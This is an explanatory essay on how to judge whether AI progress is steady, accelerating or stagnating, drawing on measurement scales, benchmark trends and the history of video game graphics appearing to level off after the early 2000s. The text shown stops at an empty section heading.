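# Is AI progress steady, accelerating or stagnating? The comparison with computer graphics and the limits of extrapolating trends

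## What would count as steady, accelerating or stagnating progress?

AI progress is improvement in what artificial intelligence systems can do. People have argued publicly about its pace since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some observers think the pace is steady, and some think it is accelerating. Others have thought, at several points in the past few years, that progress was running out. Part of the argument rests on a comparison with video game graphics, which changed dramatically between the early 1990s and the early 2000s and then seemed to improve less with each new generation of hardware. Some people conclude from that history that AI will level off too, others that it will keep improving in ways that are harder to see, and others that each advance will make the remaining flaws more noticeable.

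Testing these claims requires defining "slowing" and "accelerating", and the definitions depend on what one measures and on which scale.

### Levels, rates and shapes of growth

A quantity has a level, a rate of change, and a change in that rate. For a car, these are the distance covered, the speed and the acceleration. Strictly speaking, progress stagnates when the rate falls to about zero. When progress slows, the level still rises, but by less each year. People often confuse slowing with stagnation, but a technology can end up far ahead of where it began even if its progress slows for decades.

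Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) stays fixed. Exponential growth can be called steady, because the percentage growth rate is constant, or accelerating, because each year adds more than the year before. Someone who calls AI progress "accelerating" may mean only that it is exponential, or may mean that the doubling time is getting shorter.

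A shrinking doubling time makes growth faster than exponential. Such growth need not become infinite on some future date, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after will, if the pattern holds, eventually overtake every exponential but remain finite on any given date.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its early part looks so much like an exponential that small differences in the early data would yield very different estimates of the ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as one reason why METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, does not fit a sigmoid to its own measurements.

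Yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 1.7 doublings a year, or 3.3-fold growth. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives about 3.4 doublings, or 11-fold growth. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so small revisions to the doubling time can change the yearly factor a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that one estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR moved to a larger set of test tasks in January 2026. This revision raises the yearly factor from about 10 to about 17, and it came from the tasks and the re-scoring of existing models, not from any new model.

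### Inputs, capability, price and effects

Arguments about the pace of AI mix up four kinds of quantity. Inputs are the resources developers use, chiefly computing power ("compute") and money. The research group Epoch AI has found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months (listed among the sources of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Capability is what a model can do. The price of a given capability is the least one can spend for a model to reach a target score, as METR (2026) defines it in a review of ways to measure AI agents. Effects in the world include revenue, jobs gained and lost, and scientific results.

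Measures of AI progress can move at different speeds, or in different directions. METR quotes research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues which found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. Two people can also disagree about the same industry because one counts data centres and the other tests models. If each equal addition of compute raises capability by less than the one before, the person testing models will see diminishing returns while the person counting data centres sees only growth.

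Most of these systems are large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This takes more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date.

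Two measures of AI progress are pretraining loss and benchmark scores. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one fresh from pretraining, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. When scores get close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates better models from worse ones, which researchers call saturation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models already score above 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark.

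A capability index gets around saturation by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

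### The missing unit

Capability has no unit like the metre or the dollar, and the measure used instead can determine whether progress looks slow or fast. Suppose a model attempts a large set of tasks every year and its error rate halves each time.

| Year | Error rate | Score | Nines of reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.60 | 4 |
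| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.90 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 1.20 | 16 |

Every column describes the same model and the same answers. Measured by score, the model's progress is slowing, because it gains 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25, and can never pass 100%. The "nines of reliability" column uses the logarithm of the error rate. METR explains that the number of nines is how many times the error rate has shrunk tenfold, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two. On this scale the model gains 0.30 every year, so progress is steady. The last column gives the average number of tasks the model gets through for each failure. That number rises by 2, then 4, then 8, so progress is accelerating.

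The trend looks different on other scales. The logarithm of the odds of success, which is close to the scale Epoch AI uses for its index, rises by 1.10, then 0.85, then 0.76. This is a mild slowdown, with the gains settling towards a constant.

Real measurements have the same property. Researchers often describe the improvement of chess programs as linear, because their Elo ratings (the standard rating of chess strength) rise by similar amounts each year. Ord explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program that gains 120 Elo points a year doubles those odds every year. Ord also considers the limiting case of the tasks-per-failure column, in which a system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task. The average time between its failures would rise to infinity on that date, while its percentage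 of right answers would only reach 100.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, measures progress both by the rise in the success rate on tasks of a given length and by the growth in the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. It treats the success rate as the better measure of speed, though it finds rapid improvement on both.

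The right scale for measuring progress depends on what the model is for. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. For an autopilot, most of the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. But a mathematician with a good way of checking proofs might find a model very useful even if it succeeds only one time in twenty.

### Does capability have a good y-axis?

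Gregory Lewis (2026) turns this difficulty into a general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. To say that AI has sped up, one needs a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that existing measures can rank AI systems but do little more. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. The difference in scores has to be translated into a difference in the skill the test samples, and then into a difference in whatever people care about. These steps usually preserve which pupil is ahead, but not by how much.

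Lewis applies this to the ECI first. Epoch AI's statistical model assumes that the same S-shaped curve relates capability to score on every benchmark, with only its position and steepness varying. On a benchmark of standard steepness, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give different units, and Lewis sees no good reason why tests of chess, science and coding should all share one. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, in the sense that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in it. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in time horizons are therefore much the same finding on different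 axes, and it is a mistake to read the first as steady progress and the second as explosive progress.

Lewis argues that taking time horizons literally leads to odd conclusions, even though being measured in hours makes them look safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, this one version change was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder. A model that improved by equal steps would therefore still double its time horizon repeatedly.

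The oddity is weaker evidence than it seems. Any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all of history before them, and this is true even of quantities whose units nobody disputes, such as a firm's revenue. The example does show that minutes are a poor match for the everyday idea of ability.

Both the ECI and time horizons began to rise faster in 2024, and Lewis thinks the way they are measured may be partly responsible. Around then, developers began to release reasoning models, and many new benchmarks appeared that tested multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests do. METR's task set also combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and the trend bends near the point where the two groups meet. Lewis calls the case for this explanation "far from conclusive", since the same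 pattern would appear if the models really had started improving faster.

The best answer to Lewis is that some scales matter more than others because they track something people care about. Lizka Vaintrob made this case in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), some months before Lewis's post. Vaintrob shares Lewis's suspicion of benchmarks that lump assorted tasks together and report the fraction solved, and advises against extending their trend lines at all. But Vaintrob makes an exception for measures that estimate real quantities, such as time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and the time people save by working with AI. A commenter on Lewis's post recommends the usual engineering practice of listing the outcomes that matter and the things one can measure, then continually checking whether the measurements predict the outcomes.

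Lewis partly agrees with this position and regards economic figures as the least bad summary. But these figures can mislead too. Another commenter, who also likes revenue as a measure, notes that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

This answer holds up in part for time horizons. Employers pay for work by the hour, so the difference between a one-hour task and a one-week task has a practical meaning for them that a few index points lack. But a time horizon still depends on which tasks are chosen and whose working time is measured. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also thinks its task lengths overstate how long a professional who already knew the project would need.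 Errors like these mostly multiply every time horizon by a similar factor, so they distort the level much more than the doubling time.

Some findings do not depend on the scale, such as the order of two models or the number of months by which one group of models trails another. Vaintrob counts such lags among the sound uses of benchmark data. A sudden bend in a trend also remains under a smooth change of scale, which can turn a straight line into a curve but cannot put a corner in it. A sharp corner therefore means that either the pace or the measuring instrument changed. Gradual acceleration, however, can depend on the scale. As Ord notes, a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break its method looks for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities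 Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves on four metrics, which guards against a quirk in one of them but not against a distortion that several share.

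## Why did game graphics seem to improve less after the early 2000s?

Visual quality, like AI capability, has no natural unit, but engineers can measure the hardware behind it by counting the pixels on a screen, the bytes of memory, and the polygons a chip draws each second (polygons are the flat shapes, usually triangles, that make up a 3D scene). When people say that graphics levelled off, they mean that viewers reported smaller improvements even though these hardware figures kept multiplying.

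### From Wolfenstein 3D to the PlayStation 5

The American studio id Software released Wolfenstein 3D on 5 May 1992. The game showed a maze in first person, with walls all the same height and floors and ceilings in plain colour. Doom, from the same studio, followed in December 1993 with textured floors and rooms of varying height. Its levels were still two-dimensional maps, so no room could sit on top of another. Quake removed that limit in June 1996 with true three-dimensional spaces. It also had monsters made of polygons instead of flat pictures, and lighting that the studio calculated in advance and stored with each level.

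At first the computer's main processor did nearly all of this drawing. In November 1996, 3Dfx released its Voodoo Graphics chipset, as Peddie recounts in *Famous Graphics Chips 3Dfx's Voodoo*. It handled only 3D and needed a second card for everything else. DOS Days' *3dfx Voodoo* gives a price of $299 in February 1997 and a maximum resolution of 640×480 pixels. 3Dfx rated the chips at more than 350,000 textured triangles per second on a modest PC. In October 1999 Nvidia released the GeForce 256, which also took over positioning and lighting the polygons. Nvidia called it the first graphics processing unit and defined the term as requiring at least 10 million polygons per second, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Nvidia releases GeForce 256*. That is nearly thirty times the Voodoo's rating, but the comparison is rough because the two companies counted differently. At 30 frames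 per second, the two figures come to about 12,000 and 330,000 polygons per frame.

Screens improved too. Wolfenstein 3D and Doom drew 320×200 pixels, or 64,000 per frame. The Voodoo could fill 640×480, or about 307,000, and a modern 4K screen has 3840×2160, or 8.3 million. That is 27 times as many pixels as the Voodoo could fill but only 4.5 times as many rows, because the extra pixels add columns as well as rows. Sharpness depends on how closely pixels are spaced, so it rises more slowly than their number.

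In The Escapist's *Has Rendering Technology Stagnated?* (2018), the game developer and critic Shamus Young described how the change felt to a player. In 1993 Young's computer could not run Doom, so Young went to a Walmart to see it after hearing a rumour that an employee had put the demo on a display machine. For years afterwards, each new game astonished players, even though they had come to expect it. Young finds that Assassin's Creed Odyssey (2018) looks better than Assassin's Creed II (2009), but that the difference is smaller than the one between Wolfenstein 3D and Doom. Young dates those two earlier games to 1991 and 1993, but they were only 19 months apart, which strengthens the contrast.

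Young dates the levelling-off to 2004, when Half-Life 2 and Doom 3 came out. These games combined moving shadows, facial animation and detailed surface lighting, and Young thinks they look more like the games of 2018 than those of 2000. One reader who commented on Young's blog post about the column, *Experienced Points* (2018), preferred 2007, when Crysis came out.

Consoles make the comparison easier because each generation has fixed hardware and stays on sale for years. Shawn Layden, a former head of PlayStation, discussed the generations in an interview covered by GamesRadar+ in *Former PlayStation boss says "You're not going to see another PS1 to PS2 jump..."*. A poster in *Diminishing returns with advancing 3d hardware?*, a Beyond3D forum thread that seems to date from 2018, listed what the first four generations could draw. The table shows their remarks alongside each console's combined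 main and graphics memory.

| Console | Launch | Memory | New on screen | Layden's view of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | 1994 | 3 MB | Basic 3D, with textures that warp | |
| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | 36 MB | Stable textures, moving shadows, reflections | A jump that will not happen again |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 512 MB | High definition, programmable lighting effects | "Also remarkable" |
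| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 8 GB | Stronger versions of the same effects | Mainly better networking |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 16 GB | 4K, up to 120 frames per second | "Only dogs can hear the difference" |

Memory grew 12-fold with the PlayStation 2, 14-fold with the PlayStation 3 and 16-fold with the PlayStation 4, but only doubled with the PlayStation 5. Slower hardware growth might therefore help explain the unenthusiastic reaction to the PlayStation 5. It cannot explain the reaction to the PlayStation 4, which had the largest increase in the table but, according to both men, no new look. Part of the explanation must be how hardware power translates into a picture and how people see that picture.

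### Why extra polygons stopped showing

The simplest example is a circle, which a computer draws as a polygon whose straight edges cut inside the true curve. For a circle of radius r drawn with n edges, the largest gap between an edge and the curve is r × (1 − cos(π/n)). Once n is fairly large, this is close to 5r/n², so doubling the number of edges cuts the gap to about a quarter.

| Edges | Error at radius 100 pixels | Error for the same circle on a 4K screen (radius 450 pixels) |
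|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.6 pixels | 34 pixels |
| 16 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The change from 8 edges to 16 is easy to see. On the older screen, the change from 32 to 64 corrects an error of half a pixel, which the screen can barely display. On a sharper screen with 4.5 times as many rows, the circle needs only about twice as many edges to look equally round. For a curved surface, such as a face, doubling the detail in both directions takes four times as many polygons and cuts the error to about a quarter. The error therefore falls more slowly than the circle's as polygons are added, but it still soon drops below a pixel.

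Developers also found ways to show surface detail that took less computation than adding polygons. A bump map or normal map is an image that stores how each point on a flat polygon should reflect light, so a wall made of two triangles can look like rough brick. These techniques became common around 2004 and made the number of polygons matter less.

Experiments support this account, though all of them are small. In *Measuring and Predicting Visual Fidelity* (2025, first published in 2001), Watson, Friedman and McGaffey removed 50% or 80% of the polygons from 36 plain grey models of animals and manufactured objects, which had about 3,700 polygons each. People then rated how closely the results resembled the originals on a seven-point scale. The ratings averaged 5.2 for the 50% cut and 3.7 for the 80% cut, so at this level of detail people clearly noticed the loss. The placement of the remaining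 polygons also mattered. Models cut by 80% with the better of two simplification programs scored 4.3, not far below the 4.7 for models cut by 50% with the worse one.

As polygon counts rose, the differences became harder to see. *Assessing 3D Scan Quality Through Paired-comparisons Psychophysics* (Thorn, Pizarro and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people saw pairs of scans of the same object, made from 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 triangles, and chose the better one. They could tell 5,000 triangles from 20,000, but could not reliably tell 5,000 from 10,000 or 10,000 from 20,000. When the researchers added simple shading, even the most confident participants could not rank the three most detailed versions. The display had only 1024×768 pixels, so people might see somewhat more difference on a modern screen.

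*A Subjective Quality Evaluation of 3D Mesh with Dynamic Level of Detail* (Nguyen, Tran and Truong, 2024) covers the widest range of detail. Twenty people wearing a virtual reality headset compared five objects, which had between 6,000 and 250,000 vertices (the corner points of polygons), with simplified versions that kept from 50% down to 5% of the vertices. Going from 50% to 5% lowered ratings by two to three points on a five-point scale for the two simplest objects, but by less than 0.3 for the most detailed one. The objects also differed in shape and texture, so vertex count may not account for the whole difference.

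Players notice even less detail while they are moving. In *Velocity-Based LOD Reduction in Virtual Reality* (2023), 15 people turned their heads while a program removed polygons from a model. They did not reliably notice until about 75% of the polygons were gone, or 82% when they moved faster.

These results fit the dates well. When a frame contained about 12,000 polygons, any one object had at most a few thousand, and viewers notice changes at that level. Once frames contained hundreds of thousands, objects began to reach the range where people struggle to see a doubling. But the experiments mainly tested geometry, and games since 2004 have mostly improved in other ways, especially lighting.

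### The price of accurate light

For most of their history, games have faked light. Artists painted shadows into textures, or studios calculated the lighting once and stored it, as id Software did for Quake. Ray tracing instead follows the paths that light takes through a scene. Path tracing, its most complete form, estimates each pixel's brightness by following many random paths and averaging them. With too few paths, the picture is speckled with noise.

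Like the error in an opinion poll, this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Halving it takes four times as many paths, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A graphics card four times as fast therefore halves the noise, and the next fourfold gain in speed removes only half of what is left. Games limit the work by tracing a few paths per pixel and using software to smooth the result.

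This rule cannot explain why gains shrank after 2004, because commercial games hardly used ray tracing then. Superjump's *What is Progress?* dates its arrival to Battlefield V in 2018, and adds that many players did not think the improvement was worth the cost of the hardware. The rule does explain why so much recent computing power has had so little visible effect.

Another reason is that older games already faked realistic lighting well. A poster in the Beyond3D thread cites Gran Turismo 4, a PlayStation 2 racing game that could look nearly photographic. Its developers built each track for one set of conditions, so the game could not turn day into night. Hardware that calculates light as the game runs removes that restriction, but a screenshot taken at noon may look much the same as before. Shuhei Yoshida, another former PlayStation executive, said he could barely tell whether a game uses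 ray tracing without seeing both versions side by side, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ex-PlayStation exec says Sony can't keep increasing the graphics power*.

### What the eye can resolve

Sharper screens help only up to the limit of human eyesight. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured that limit in 18 people using a screen that slid towards and away from them. The display industry commonly assumes the limit is 60 pixels per degree of the visual field, a figure that comes from the standard eye chart. The participants averaged 94, and some reached 120.

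For someone sitting three screen heights from a television, 480 rows of pixels come to about 25 pixels per degree, 1080 rows to 57, and the 2160 rows of a 4K set to 113. At that distance, the average person can see all of the improvement from 480 to 1080 rows but only part of the improvement from 1080 to 4K, and 8K would add almost nothing. At a desk, one and a half screen heights from a monitor, 4K gives only 57 pixels per degree, so PC players still have more room for improvement than people on a sofa. In 2004 almost nobody played at resolutions near the limit of eyesight, so that limit, like path tracing, matters more for the recent past than for the original slowdown.

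The Weber–Fechner law, from nineteenth-century psychology, is a more general idea about perception. Ernst Weber found that the smallest change people notice is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. Someone who can barely tell 11 candles from 10 would need about 110 to notice a difference from 100. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

This law predicts shrinking gains only when hardware grows more slowly than exponentially. If the number of polygons grows tenfold with every console, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, and viewers should report equal gains. If perceived gains shrink while hardware keeps growing exponentially, there must be another cause.

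The headset experiment suggests that perceived quality flattens well beyond what a single logarithmic law predicts, as one would expect when errors become too small to see. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their ratings with a logarithmic formula like Fechner's, but each object needed its own coefficients. These imply that, at a distance of 5 metres, doubling the vertices adds about 0.6 points to the simplest object's rating and 0.07 to the most detailed object's. Under a single logarithmic law, the two gains would be equal.

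### A fixed target and changes that happen once

Much of the industry was aiming at a fixed target, photorealism, where nobody can tell a game's images from photographs. If each generation of hardware halved the remaining difference, the visible gains would shrink each time, just as a model's yearly gains in score shrink if its error rate halves every year. The reader who chose Crysis as the turning point said that by 2007 people could not always tell still images of its foliage from photographs. Faces and movement were much further from photorealism, and in many games they still are.

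The fixed target of realism matters less for games that do not aim at it. Nintendo has told its customers for 40 years that graphics are not its priority, and many small studios now choose an old-fashioned look. Young thinks that games made "huge artistic strides" in colour, framing and set design after 2009, when the technical gains were small.

The big improvements of the 1990s also included changes that could happen only once. Games moved from flat pictures to polygons, from a fixed viewpoint to one that could turn in any direction, and from the main processor to dedicated graphics chips. Each change made new subjects and ways of playing possible. Wolfenstein 3D was a simple shooting game, while Deus Ex, eight years later, had conversations, security systems, branching stories and lighting that affected whether enemies noticed the player. The move to programmable lighting effects in the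 early 2000s was perhaps the last change of this kind, leaving studios to refine the 3D graphics they already had.

This explanation fits the timing. It also accounts for the impression that new kinds of game became rarer in big-budget releases at about the same time as visual leaps became rarer. Its weakness is that people usually recognise a change of kind only afterwards. Several people in these debates expected virtual reality to be another such change, but it has not replaced the flat screen.

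### What better graphics cost

Even the improvements that viewers could still see took more labour to produce. In the comments on game researcher Juul's 2008 blog post *Are game graphics at a point of diminishing returns?*, one reader estimated that normal maps and the lighting that goes with them had doubled or tripled the time it takes to make each piece of art. The reader thought most players could see the benefit, but that it fell well short of justifying the extra work. Another reader disagreed and expected better tools, such as motion capture, to keep costs under control.

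Later budgets support the first reader's view. Insomniac Games spent about $300 million on Marvel's Spider-Man 2 (2023), more than three times the budget of the first game five years earlier, according to leaked documents cited in The Star's *Video games can't afford to look this good* (2024). The game sold more than 11 million copies, but Sony still laid off several members of the studio. Only part of such a budget goes on graphics, and Koster acknowledges in *The cost of games* that solid data on what games cost is hard to get.

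Many players also stopped choosing games for their realism. Millions play Minecraft, Roblox and Fortnite, whose graphics are simple or old, and The Star quotes a former executive of the publisher Square Enix who thinks that lavish visuals mainly attract players in their forties and fifties. Part of the plateau was therefore a choice, because studios have good reason not to double their art budgets for a difference few customers notice, even when the hardware allows it. Young's Escapist column adds that expensive art makes publishers cautious, since a game that costs so much has to appeal to almost everyone.

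Hardware also became worse value for money. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, and chip designers had to find other ways to add performance. Posters in the Beyond3D thread remembered new graphics cards coming out every year, with updated versions in between, whereas by 2018 a card from 2014 could still run the newest games. The GeForce 256 cost $199 in 1999, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce 256 celebrates its 25th birthday* estimates at about $373 in 2024 money. In 2024 Sony charged $700 for the PlayStation 5 Pro, an improved version of an existing console, and HotHardware's *Ex-PlayStation Boss* reported a "frosty reception".

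### Did graphics really level off?

In August 2025 an X user looked at an image from Battlefield 6 and asked whether games had looked like this for ten years. Creative Bloq reported that the post had more than 15 million views within four days. Some of those who replied saw no improvement since the PlayStation 3. Others cited ray-traced lighting, smoke and debris made of many particles, higher frame rates and 4K screens. One pointed out that much of the improvement is hidden in online videos but is obvious to anyone playing on a 4K monitor. The eyesight measurements are consistent with this, given how close people sit to their monitors.

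Much of the progress also went into things that still pictures can't show. Worlds became larger and more crowded, light could change with the time of day, and objects broke and fell more convincingly. One reader who answered Young estimated that geometry per scene had grown nearly tenfold between the last two console generations, and argued that bigger and more detailed levels had changed how games play. The usual reply is that these are additions to older inventions. A Beyond3D poster argued that a day-night cycle makes a racing simulator better, but that inventing the racing simulator was a much bigger step.

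Another argument for continued progress is that people get used to each improvement and notice it only when it is gone, so their reports understate how much has changed. For example, a reader of Young's blog went back to Dragon Age: Inquisition (2014) after playing Red Dead Redemption 2 (2018) and found that animation they remembered as good now looked second-rate. Adaptation probably does lead people to underrate progress in general, but it does not explain why they began to report less of it around 2004, since people also adapted in the 1990s and were still amazed by every new game.

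In a 2008 post, Juul suggested that taste might keep up with technology. The post compared two pictures, one with and one without ambient occlusion, a method of adding soft shadows where surfaces meet. Juul and many readers, including a professional graphic artist, could see only a slight difference, but Juul imagined that in ten years everyone might find it obvious which looked better. The technique did spread, because it took little computing power. But when Juul returned to the discussion about five years later, the new post said that far more people now accepted diminishing returns as a real problem.

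Some of the disagreement comes from confusing slowing with stagnation. There is good evidence of diminishing returns for still images, because they follow from the geometry, appear in experiments, and are described by people who worked on several generations of consoles. But graphics did not stagnate, since people can still tell new from old when they see both together. How much the overall pace of improvement fell is much less certain, because no one seems to have measured it.

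The Beyond3D thread began with a proposal to have people rate screenshots from every period since the Atari 2600 of 1977, mixed with photographs and works of art, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings would then be plotted against the year the hardware came out. The poster expected the curve to bend in the early to mid-2000s but never ran the survey. Another participant objected that screenshots leave out everything a player does.

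The scale is a bigger problem. A score of 10 was supposed to mean that the viewer could not tell whether the picture came from a game, a camera or an artist, so ratings would have to flatten as games approached that point, just as scores on an AI benchmark do near 100%. It would be better to ask people to choose between pairs of pictures, as Thorn and colleagues did with their scans, because nobody would have to judge how close either picture came to perfection. If 95% of viewers picked the PlayStation 2 game over the PlayStation game, but only 60% picked the PlayStation 5 game over the PlayStation 4 game, that would show how much less visible the improvement had become.

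## What can the history of graphics tell us about AI?

The history of graphics is a useful guide to AI only to the extent that the same causes affect progress in both. Graphics seemed to improve less over time because the remaining errors became hard to see, realism was a fixed target, the biggest changes could happen only once, and better art cost too much. AI progress should come to look similar where these causes are also present, but any resemblance without them is a coincidence.

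### Three arguments from graphics

The simplest argument is that AI is reaching the same kind of plateau as graphics, because the visible improvements between generations of graphics shrank and stayed small, and the improvements between AI models have been shrinking too. The observation about graphics comes from Young's column in The Escapist, and the one about AI comes from other writers. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, inferred from the smaller improvements between models that the period of rapid progress might be over. In EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), Brian Basgen of Emerson College asked whether language models were a "plateau technology", and suggested that further progress might need breakthroughs in other branches of AI.

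In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for Time, Garrison Lovely (2025) argues that the public will miss much of AI's continuing progress because models now improve mainly at specialised work, while people judge them by their own everyday requests. In June 2023 the best model did barely better than guessing on the hardest part of a test of PhD-level science questions, but by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Time later removed the essay's reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that MIT had retracted, but the benchmark results do not depend on that paper.

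Lovely does not mention graphics. The reasoning still matches the defence of Battlefield 6 that online videos hid its improvements.

The third argument comes from SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference. A software engineer who attended in the 1980s and 1990s recalled its film show, two hours of new techniques from universities and Hollywood. Every year the films included something important that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or the way light falls on a textured surface. An adventurer in flickering torchlight looked real until the following year, when a new algorithm for moving hair made the old hair look like a cartoon. The engineer concludes that people don't notice what an impressive result lacks until they see a better one, and suspects that the same is true of AI models.

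If so, people will tend to underestimate how much is still missing. The engineer's example is continuous learning, the ability to pick up new skills while doing a job. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI still needed continuous learning to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can. The engineer had never heard Altman mention that gap before.

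*A Divisive Question*, an essay in the games-business newsletter Push to Talk, compares AI with technologies that improved exponentially, including the chips in successive Nintendo consoles. It draws on Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Solar panels get about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in production, would cut their price by almost 90%.

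The essay predicts that AI will become cheaper in the same way, but concedes that cheaper models won't necessarily be smarter. This matters because graphics chips kept improving exponentially for years after players stopped seeing large gains. One reader of the essay thought the models' improvement was more likely to be logarithmic, and cited self-driving cars. The reader estimated that Google was 80% of the way to a self-driving car in 2018 and only 90% of the way seven years later.

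### Does AI have a ceiling?

Photorealism was a target before anyone made a video game, and anyone could compare a screen with a photograph to see what remained to be done. Some uses of AI have a similar limit. Once a model translates a menu correctly or gives the right date for a battle, a better model can only match it.

Nobody has identified a ceiling for AI as a whole. It can't be human performance, which chess programs passed long ago. Training data quality doesn't always set the limit either. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) cites research in which language models learned chess from games between weak players and played better than any of them.

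Carlini, a computer scientist, compares AI with trying to reach the moon. A taller tower gets closer and a hot-air balloon gets closer still, but physics explains why neither can get there. No known law limits language models in this way. People have proposed limits, for example that models could never learn from only a few examples or reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, but models have already at least partly passed several of them. Carlini himself was fairly certain in about 2021 that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

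These failed predictions weaken the claim that AI must level off as graphics did, but they do not show that AI will keep improving, since there may be a ceiling that nobody has found. Carlini still expected something fundamental to prevent exponential growth in capability, but admitted having no idea what it would be. In March 2025, Carlini thought it possible that AGI would arrive within three years, and also possible that progress would plateau for five.

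### Who judges the result?

People judge the quality of a picture by eye, much as they judge casual chat by reading it. If two answers are both clear and correct, few people can say which came from the better model. In August 2025 Altman said that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025). Basgen took this as a possible sign that language models in general were near their limits, but Altman was talking only about chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6 after the rocky rollout* reported that OpenAI was betting on agents, which carry out complex tasks over long periods.

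People who give models small tasks still report seeing little change. Steve Jones (October 2026) wrote in *Today's AI*, a post on a blog for database administrators, that four successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model seemed "the same to me". He accepted that benchmark scores had risen but was sceptical of them, and said he did not use the models for large tasks. He also asked whether a smarter model is any better for someone who never uses the extra intelligence.

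It isn't for that person, but software developers seem to be in a different position. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Developers may switch because a new model is cheaper or because their tools make it the default, so the data do not prove that they get better results. But few seem to think that an older model will do just as well.

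The larger difference is that an improvement nobody can see has no value in a picture but can matter a great deal in an AI system's answer. For example, a patient may be unable to tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible mistake, yet recover only after the right treatment. Software tests, laboratory experiments and proof checkers can detect improvements that a casual reader would miss. The limits of human judgement could therefore make AI seem to plateau while it keeps becoming more useful.

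This supports Lovely's argument, provided that the hidden progress can be detected somewhere, whether in tests, businesses or laboratories. Otherwise, nobody could distinguish it from stagnation.

### Noticing what is missing

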